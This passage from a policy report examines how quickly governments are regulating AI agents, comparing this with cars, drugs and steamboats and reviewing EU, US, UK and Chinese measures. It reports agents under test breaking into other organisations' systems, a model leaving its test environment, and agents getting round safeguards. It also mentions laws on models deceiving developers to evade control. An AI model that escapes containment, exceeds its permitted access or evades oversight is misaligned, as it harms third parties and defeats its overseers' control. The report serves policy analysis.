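Licensing also did not keep other designs available. Gans cites research finding that military needs, rather than safety or efficiency, drove the choice of reactor technology. A licence shows that a particular reactor is acceptable, but it gives nobody a reason to develop a different kind. Collingridge used nuclear power as an example of an inflexible technology because its plants are huge, take years to build and need special infrastructure. Even though regulators were in place before the first plant opened, they had to deal with reactors that were very expensive to alter once construction had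 begun.

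## How fast are governments responding to AI agents?

Companies began selling AI agents widely in early 2025. By early December 2026, governments had published guidance on agents, applied older laws to them and drafted at least one bill, but no binding safety rule specifically for agent developers appears to have taken effect anywhere. Laws on the AI models inside agents came sooner. California's law has applied to the largest model developers since January 2026, and the European Union has been able to fine them since August.

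### Sales, use and disclosure

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser to order groceries or fill in forms, to American subscribers who paid $200 a month. The start-up Cognition had put its programming agent, Devin, on general sale a month earlier, so the starting date could be slightly earlier. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large companies also began building their own agents into browsers and apps in early 2025, according to Stanford HAI, a university AI institute.

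Mass use is harder to date. In a mid-2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents somewhere in the business, and another 39 per cent said it was experimenting with them. People who answer such surveys probably take more interest in AI than most, so the true shares may have been lower. Consumers seem to be further behind. In November 2026 the CMA (2026), Britain's competition and consumer regulator, described personal agents as a technology that most people would not have used. An update can also turn a chatbot into an agent, so some people may have one without knowing it.

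Developers disclose little about how safe their agents are. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with the developers. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Thirteen agents could work with very little supervision, but developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those. The index measures disclosure, so a developer may have tested an agent thoroughly without publishing the results, but buyers cannot tell whether it did.

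### Agents that left their tests

Three leading AI companies disclosed in 2026 that agents they were testing had got into other organisations' computer systems. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

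These incidents apparently injured nobody. They are treated here as the first serious harm because of the break-ins themselves, as the Morris program of 1988 was. An earlier date is possible, because in November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming agent against about 30 organisations. But people chose those targets, which makes it harder to separate harm done by the technology from harm done by its users.

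In the 2026 incidents, the companies that built the agents were also running the tests, so there was no user to blame. The earlier histories suggest that governments respond faster to such incidents than to scattered mistakes by agents in ordinary use.

### The official response in 2026

Officials had begun work on agents before the July break-in. The main measures were:

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Kind |
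|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Singapore's framework for organisations using agents | Soft law |
| 17 February | US AI Agent Standards Initiative | Preparation for soft law |
| By about mid-year | China's Implementation Opinions on agents | Soft law |
| 29 June | Draft of Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July | Bill |
| 2 August | EU gains power to enforce its rules on AI models | Binding rule, written for models |
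| 8 October | British data protection regulator turns to agents | Existing law applied |
| 20 October | US agencies' ten practices for agent incidents | Soft law |
| 30 October | Joint statement by four British regulators | Existing law applied |

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the framework as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The framework advises organisations to choose suitable tasks, limit what an agent can access and do on its own, require a person's approval at important points, test the agent, and inform and train the people who use it. The advice is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, rather than companies that build the models.

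Deployers decide whether an agent can make payments or change customers' records, so they have more control over their agents than drivers had over the design of their cars. Guidance for deployers is useful whatever rules apply to the agents' makers.

The American initiative began on 17 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three aims, which are to support industry-led standards, develop open-source protocols, and fund research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* presents it as a way to get agents "widely adopted with confidence". The announcement itself did not set any standards. In October, three months after the Hugging Face break-in,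 three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, handling and reporting incidents with agents, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

China's text is the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Chinese policy opinions guide officials and industry, so I have classed them as soft law, although Chinese companies have strong reasons to follow them. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer compared the Implementation Opinions with measures from other governments and international bodies. The abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), lists only two binding laws, the EU AI Act and a Japanese law to promote AI, and both cover AI in general. Backer also finds that governments use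 words such as "oversight" and "accountability" for quite different purposes, mainly market integrity in Singapore and modernisation directed by the Communist Party in China.

### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June. His office's announcement, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), presents it mainly as a way to open the market for consumer agents. Large online platforms would have to let a customer's agent use their services on the same terms as the customer. Companies offering these agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove any that broke the rules.

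The bill would also create something close to a maker rule. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that agents, and in effect their providers, would owe users duties that no contract could waive. They would have to protect users' data, avoid foreseeable harm, follow instructions and keep auditable records. Violations could lead to large civil penalties.

The bill does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the booking platform or the agent's provider.

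Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, and cited the incident. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee. As with the 1962 drug law, the draft already existed when the incident happened and only partly addressed it, since the bill is mostly about shopping and access to platforms. A companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, addresses the problem more directly. It would require secure testing of advanced models before release, but its incident reporting system would be voluntary.

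### Britain applies the laws it has

British regulators relied on existing law. On 8 October the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. It then turned to AI agents, whose autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", an ICO director said (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards, and it asked businesses for evidence on how they control agents (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*).

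On 30 October the ICO, the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Ofcom issued a joint statement through their cooperation forum, the DRCF. The statement was mainly about consumers. It covered the regulators' work and how existing law applies to personal agents, according to the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers, setting out what they expected of companies, the DRCF announced. In the letter, they complained that companies' engagement had "not been consistently early or open", according to Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*. Loosemore adds that no senior figure in government seems to have published a position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf.

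Meta tested this approach on 24 November by launching Muse, a personal agent, in Britain. It had told the CMA of its plans only several weeks before. After talks with the regulator, Meta made its terms and conditions fairer, though the CMA did not say how. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). In the same week, the financial regulator, the FCA, published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

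Existing law therefore had some effect before any rule on agents existed, which supports the argument that new technologies are rarely free of all regulation when they arrive. But Meta did not need approval to launch Muse, and the CMA was still negotiating with the company on launch day. Consumer law requires Meta to describe Muse honestly and treat its customers fairly, but doesn't specify how a company must test an agent before selling it. The CMA also advised customers to check their settings and perhaps start slowly, which is sensible but leaves some of the safety work to them.

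### State laws on AI models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate companies that train the most powerful models. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that builds an agent on an OpenAI model generally has no duties under either law, even if its agent has access to thousands of bank accounts.

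SB 53 covers some of the dangers that agents pose. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. But such a risk qualifies only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, may not have been reportable. New York's law will shorten the deadline to 72 hours.

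### How well the EU AI Act fits agents

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, five months before Operator went on sale, and its drafters had not seen AI agents in wide use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but that many may escape its strictest duties.

Those duties cover only high-risk systems, which are safety components of certain regulated products and systems intended for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that can do almost anything on a computer has no obvious intended use. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission proposed to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's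 other documents suggested that such uses were feasible and likely.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Gardhouse and colleagues think accuracy and consistency are good measures for a program that recognises images, because someone can mark each answer right or wrong, but poor measures for agents. They describe a vending machine in Anthropic's office that Claude ran for about a month in 2025. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to employees' tastes, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to people who asked, and lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Claude did many of the individual steps competently, so I doubt an accuracy score would have predicted these losses.

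Dividing responsibility is also difficult. The Act distinguishes between the company that provides the model, the company that provides the finished system, and the deployer. The model's provider usually has the most technical knowledge, but it cannot foresee every risk that arises once someone connects the model to particular tools. The deployer knows the setting but knows much less about the model.

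A 2026 amendment is meant to close part of this gap. If a company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, that company becomes its legal provider, and the original provider must help by supplying documents, information about known limitations and technical access. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use, and adding such a statement seems easy.

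Companies don't yet have to meet the high-risk duties. The first were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but on 29 June the Council of the EU gave final approval to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A company that uses an agent to screen job applicants, for example, has until December 2027, nearly three years after the first agents went on general sale. The delay would give legislators time to fix the mismatch that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, but the Council presented the delay as simplification.

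The Act's separate rules on general-purpose models suit agents better and already apply. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that follow the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice must always assess four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They also have to test how a model answers single requests and how it behaves inside an agent, using tools over many steps.

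### The EU's first investigations

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on model providers. It can ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

Lawyers disagree about whether these powers reach a model that a company is still testing. The Act exempts research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, written for things placed on the market, so it is unclear how it applies when an unreleased model affects a real system. The Commission says providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run.

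The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy, because a break-in harms its victims whether or not the model is on sale. But some of the Act's remedies would do little in these cases. A recall has no effect if no customer has the model, and Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a provider can say it has shut a model down and moved to another. A fine would still penalize the provider, if the courts accept that the Act applies.

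The Commission admitted that OpenAI had not submitted a required report about a May incident in which its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. A Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

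In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the break-ins, which *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described as the first test of enforcement. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a 4 December Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

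Five months from the Hugging Face break-in to a possible investigation is fairly quick, but a decision may take much longer. If the case took two years, as the Commission's case against X did, a fine over the agents would come around the end of 2028.

### The six dates

For the United States, the dates so far are as follows.

| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator, though Devin went on sale a month earlier |
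| Mass use | Unknown | No reliable count of people using agents |
| First widely reported serious harm | July 2026 | Agents under test broke into Hugging Face |
| First soft law | About mid-2026 | Security advice on agents from the "Five Eyes" countries, which include the United States |
| First user rule | None | Only general law applies |
| First maker rule | None for agents | January 2026 if SB 53 counts |

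By December 2026, the regulatory lag had reached almost two years from first sale and about five months from the first serious harm, and it was still growing. If SB 53 counts as the first maker rule, the lag was one year from first sale, and the rule came about six months before that harm.

| Technology | Years from first sale to first soft law | Years from first sale to first maker rule |
|---|---|---|
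| Internet | 0 | 9 |
| AI agents | 1 to 2 | At least 2, or 1 if SB 53 counts |
| Electricity | 2 | 6 |
| Aircraft | 2 | 17 |
| Social media | 4 | 21 |
| Steamboats | 29 | 31 |
| Cars | Nearly 30 | 70 |

By this measure governments are not late in regulating agents. None of the other six technologies had an American rule for its makers within two years of first sale. The comparison makes the response to agents look somewhat faster than it was, because SB 53 and the EU's rules on models came out of years of earlier work on AI in general. When agents arrived, legislators were already working on AI and had some drafts and, in Europe, a new office.

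SB 53 should count for large developers that sell agents built on their own models, because it gives them a safety duty, though a narrow one aimed at catastrophes. American legislators have written no equivalent for the many companies that build agents on someone else's model, so the longer lag applies to them. Two years is also a long time for this technology. Anthropic's vending agent went from losing money to running its shop fairly competently in about six months.

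## What do these histories imply for AI agents?

These histories are a guide to AI agents only as far as agents resemble cars, medicines and the other technologies in this report. Agents closely resemble them in who gets blamed, but not in how a maker can change or withdraw the product.

### How far the comparison holds

An agent's mistake, like a car crash, can have several causes. The user may have given careless instructions, the deployer may have allowed too much access, or the company that trained the model may have left a fault in it. Many agents also rely on tools from other suppliers, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these suppliers often fall outside the main categories of the EU AI Act. Similar uncertainty about what caused car crashes let legislators concentrate on drivers for more than sixty years.

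Aircraft are a more hopeful parallel, because airlines asked for rules in the 1920s. The heads of leading AI companies backed slower development in September 2026, and some developers have asked for compulsory audits, according to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026). But airlines expected a government certificate to bring them passengers. An AI company that slows down alone loses customers, so it has reason to support a rule only if the rule also binds its rivals. It is also easier for companies to support a rule that requires little work. Winter and Bullock recall that no AI company opposed the basic idea of a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, but that rule would only have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

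The largest difference between AI agents and these earlier technologies is that an agent's maker can often change or switch off every copy at once, if the agent runs on the maker's own servers. The FDA had to track down Elixir Sulfanilamide buyer by buyer, and car recalls depend on owners bringing their cars in. Selling a product early is much safer when it can be withdrawn easily, provided somebody acts promptly. EU authorities can order a company to withdraw a system and can ask other firms to cut off access to it. But the AI Act explicitly requires authorities to act after a serious incident only when the system is high-risk. For general-purpose models, the Commission decides whether to step in.

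Remote control also makes inspection harder. A boiler changed little in the months after it passed inspection, but a company can update an agent overnight, so the version on sale may not be the one that passed. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats clinical trials as an imperfect model for AI because an audit before release has a "moving target".

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, because anyone can copy the files and run them privately. Winter and Bullock make a similar point about stolen weights. The closest historical case is the altered microbe that worried biologists in 1974, which would have multiplied if it escaped. The biologists took their strictest precautions before the experiment. By the same reasoning, a company should do more testing before it publishes weights than before it sells an agent it can still switch off. Regulators could still act against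 businesses that run agents on a published model, but a criminal could keep using it.

Copies of an agent also spread and act faster than inspectors can work. An inspector could visit every steamboat on a river, but a popular agent might be working for a million people within days. Copies of one model do share the same faults, so an inspector can learn something about all of them by testing one. Performance also depends on the setting. Anthropic's vending agent did much better in the company's own offices than at the *Wall Street Journal*, so a useful test has to include the tools and permissions the agent will have and the people it will deal with.

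### Build the capacity first

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI without regulating it heavily yet. They start from four assumptions:

- AI may change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and this could happen within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to control them.
- A technology with important military uses will need some government oversight.
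- Competent agencies take years to build.

If all four hold, a government that waits for clear danger will have to act without the staff or information it needs. Winter and Bullock would therefore have governments start now to require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, introduce audits and hire experts. They would add detailed safety rules later, if evidence showed a need for them. As an example of the risk of making rules too early, they cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

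Several of the histories support building regulatory capacity. The SEC acted quickly after the flash crash, as did Congress after thalidomide, because each could build on an existing system. The 1838 steamboat Act failed largely because few inspectors understood boilers.

But an agency that knows about a problem may lack the power to fix it. The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a law on adults' online privacy in 2000 and never got one. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. They also note that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, which is a good reason to put these powers in the same statute that funds the staff. They accept that an agency may use new powers too eagerly, and rely on elected officials to restrain it.

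They are less convincing when they argue that governments should spend almost without limit, because even a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome would repay the cost. That reasoning would justify nearly any programme, so it doesn't help governments choose between them. The case for hiring good inspectors does not depend on it.

### Wait and let the courts learn

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that legislators are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Companies reorganise around a statute, and inertia then keeps it in place even if it is bad. One of their examples is a California rule on flammable furniture, which in effect became a national standard and spread the use of flame retardants that may be toxic.

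In the meantime they would rely on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. A court can ask whether an agent's design was defective, whether its maker gave adequate warnings and whether its user was careless. When a victim cannot show exactly what went wrong, a court can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself. Lawsuits also uncover facts that legislators could not have known. Court filings in the social media cases, for example, revealed Meta's abandoned study of people who gave up Facebook.

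Few victims of steamboat explosions sued, which is a reason not to rely on courts. Courts can also act very late. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta came 22 years after Facebook launched. Many mistakes by agents, such as booking an overpriced hotel room, will cost too little to justify a lawsuit.

Dickinson and Frazier reply that acting slowly is better than locking in a mistake. But a decision not to regulate can be locked in too, as Section 230 shows. In 2025 Congress considered a ban on enforcing state AI laws, initially for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because they thought Congress was unlikely to reverse it or to pass much AI legislation of its own.

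The red flag law shows that a rule can outlive its purpose. But these histories cannot show whether regulating too early is a more common mistake than regulating too late, because they cover technologies that succeeded. An invention stopped by an early rule would have left little trace.

### Regulate what agents do

In *History's message about regulating AI* (Brookings, 2019), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued that the law should address a technology's effects. He wrote that governments had regulated railway rates and worker safety instead of tracks and switches. By that reasoning, a ban on discrimination in lending should bind a bank whether a clerk or an AI agent refuses the loan.

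*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives a more technical reason for the same approach. One general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help choose tenants. These uses have little in common except technical features such as the model's size, which predict harm poorly. Rules aimed at the model therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

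British regulators have had some success with this approach, using consumer law to get fairer terms from Meta for its Muse agent. But Wheeler's railway example leaves out locomotives, whose boilers a federal agency inspected, apparently with success. The 1852 steamboat Act and the 1966 car law also regulated the machines themselves.

The break-ins of 2026 are also hard to address by regulating uses, because the agents were still being tested and had no customers. Laws against hacking apply after a break-in, and only a duty on the developer could have required stronger containment beforehand.

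Wheeler has since given more weight to the conduct of companies. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws on the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to propose an expert agency that would first give competitors fair access to computing power and models, then oversee safety tests, audits and consumer protection. Wheeler thinks the second step is impossible without the first. The drug laws suggest otherwise, because the FDA has reviewed companies' evidence since 1938 without making them share their products with rivals. Safety inspectors need access to an AI agent, but they can inspect it without its maker giving competitors access too.

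### Rules that wait for a trigger

A government could also pass a rule now that takes effect only when some measurement crosses a set threshold. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes this for robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. Liu divides the delay in regulation into three parts: the time before officials can see a change, the time before institutions respond, and the time before help reaches the people affected. Such rules are meant to shorten the first two.

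In Liu's example, a warehouse company reports how many hours its robots and its workers spend on each kind of task. A review might begin if robot hours rose by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. Liu describes the figures as illustrative, and they concern jobs rather than safety. A trigger for AI agents might count how many can spend money without a person's approval, or how often agents attempt to exceed their permissions. Passing a set threshold could make outside testing compulsory. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour an adjustable cap on a technology's scale, which would need similar measurements.

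A trigger can fail to activate during a crash. In the flash crash, the market stopped falling just short of the point that would have halted all trading. Stock prices are at least easy to measure, and exchanges record them continuously. Nobody has comparable figures for agents, so a trigger for agents would first need a rule requiring companies to report them. Liu warns that companies may manipulate the numbers they report, and recommends outside checks and regular changes to the thresholds.

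### What steamboats say about SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, depended on a threshold that would soon have gone out of date. The bill would mainly have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to assess the models' risks and keep the ability to shut them down completely.

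Analysts expected the cost of that much computing to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the law would soon have stopped covering large models as they became cheaper to train. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but not the $100 million threshold. Winter and Bullock cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying its R1 system. That figure leaves out the cost of earlier experiments, but it is still far below $100 million.

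A separate legal argument against SB 1047 is that it resembles the steamboat Act of 1838, which never defined "safe". The bill likewise left important details for a state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models to settle. On this view, the later steamboat Acts show that an AI law needs precise standards, a central expert regulator and rules on how people use the technology.

The point about use fits agents well, because their danger depends so much on what they have permission to do. The demand for precision in the statute is less convincing. In 1838 untrained inspectors each decided alone what was safe, while SB 1047 would have given the task to a specialised board. The $100 million threshold, the precise part of the bill, would have become outdated soonest. Engineers kept revising the boiler code, and officials the guidelines on recombinant DNA, because neither had to ask a legislature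 to change each number. A law on agents could state the duties and name an agency to set and update the figures.

### Compulsory reports of accidents and near misses

Voluntary reporting of nanomaterials missed about 90 per cent of the products likely to be on sale, which is good evidence that incident reports have to be compulsory. Europe already requires airlines and others in civil aviation to report safety occurrences.

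AI laws require some reporting, but mostly after harm is done. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of an incident. Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a death within 10 and other serious incidents within 15, but does not have to report near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely use them as warnings. For an agent, a near miss might be an attempt to delete a company's customer records that a person stopped at the approval step.

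An incident report on an agent also has to record more than one on a chatbot. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) draws on the views of 23 experts and recommends recording how independently the agent was acting, what it delegated, what it had stored in memory and how it interacted with other agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four general collections of AI incidents and finds that one partly covers such details and the other three do not explicitly cover them.

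Users and victims, not only companies, need a way to report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Regulators would have to protect the reports, which can contain private data or show attackers where an agent is weak. They would also need enough staff to read them, because compulsory reporting can bring in many more reports, as it did for data breaches under the GDPR.

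### An independent investigator

Boiler makers disagreed about why boilers burst until the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute to burst some deliberately in a quarry. Investigators would similarly test an AI agent by running the same version again, with the same tools and instructions, to see whether the failure recurs. They would need the power to make a company preserve that version, since an update might otherwise destroy the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators look for causes in training and design choices as well as in the event.

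Companies usually investigate their own AI incidents. The EU AI Act requires providers to look into serious incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific duty on providers of AI systems to report the results. The code of practice sets higher expectations for companies that make the most capable models. Meta was slow to hand over Molly Russell's data, which suggests that outsiders need a legal right to such records.

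Aviation also shows why an investigator should be separate from the regulator. The 1926 Act gave the Commerce Department both jobs, so it could end up judging its own rules. The United States later created the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not write the rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal to bring this separation to AI and to keep incident reports apart from legal liability, so that companies have less reason to hide mistakes. The protection should cover only the report and not the conduct it describes, because otherwise a company could escape a lawsuit by reporting the incident first.

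### Inspectors who understand agents

Much of the expertise on AI is inside the companies that regulators would inspect, as was the case with steamboats in 1838. Congress responded in 1852 in part by paying steamboat inspectors a salary.

Low salaries are now a serious obstacle to hiring technical staff for AI regulation. Gardhouse and colleagues report that senior technical staff at the EU's AI Office earn $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. METR, a private organisation that tests models mainly for dangers connected with agents, offers $200,000 to $340,000. In late 2025 the AI Office had 125 staff to cover research funding, policy and enforcement, while METR had 30 for a much narrower job. Governments could charge AI companies fees, as the FDA has done for drug reviews since 1992. They could also certify private inspectors and accept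 their work, as California did with insurers' boiler inspectors.

Inspectors also need something definite to test, as steamboat inspectors had in the hydrostatic test. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals that would make developers show that certain risks stay below a set limit, as nuclear regulators require. But people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about what makes an aircraft fit to fly. Inspectors could begin with narrower tests, such as whether an agent stops when told to, stays within its permissions and resists instructions hidden in a web page. They would have to repeat the tests after major updates and whenever an agent got access to more powerful tools.

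### Bills drafted early and reviewed often

Most of the American safety laws that passed soon after a disaster followed earlier bills or hearings. Lawmakers who want to regulate agents already have many drafts to draw on. By February 2026, members of Congress had introduced more than 300 bills on AI and state legislators about 1,200, according to Brookings. But a large number of drafts does not mean that agreement is close, since Congress also had many food and drug bills before it passed a law in 1906.

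A useful draft law would address a likely accident, such as an agent under test breaking into a hospital's computers. It might cover containment during tests, access for investigators and the power to order a shutdown. If these parts were separate, legislators could pass the one that fitted the accident that occurred and avoid the kind of mismatch between law and accident seen in the 1962 drug law.

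Review dates would stop such a law from becoming another red flag law. Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, and mandatory studies of whether the law worked. They also favour sunrise clauses, which delay a law until an agency is able to enforce it. But an industry could remove a law that has a sunset clause just by stalling its renewal, and the drug industry delayed reform for five years in the 1930s. A sunrise clause may leave an agency waiting for money that legislators will not provide until the law is in force.

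A mixed design would reduce both risks. Duties to test agents and report accidents would stay in force until legislators replaced them, while technical limits would expire unless the agency renewed them, perhaps every year. The recombinant DNA guidelines changed about every three months, so frequent reviews are practical. A law with a delayed start could set a deadline for taking effect and provide money for staff before then.

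### Duties on makers as well as users

Seat belts needed rules for both manufacturers and drivers. AI agents also have a deployer between the maker and the user, so the duties would fall on three groups. The maker would test the model, provide a reliable way to stop it and fix faults in every copy. The deployer would limit what the agent can access and decide which actions need a person's approval. The user would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

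Each duty should match what its holder can control. Liu recommends this for robots, along with records linking each model version to the company that set it up and where it worked. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a deployer cannot supervise an agent without the technical tools to monitor and override it, so the maker would have to supply those tools.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on large developers, which avoids the problem of classifying models but leaves start-ups out. A duty that grew with an agent's access would cover a start-up whose agent handles customers' money, and would require little of a large company whose agent only sorts photographs.
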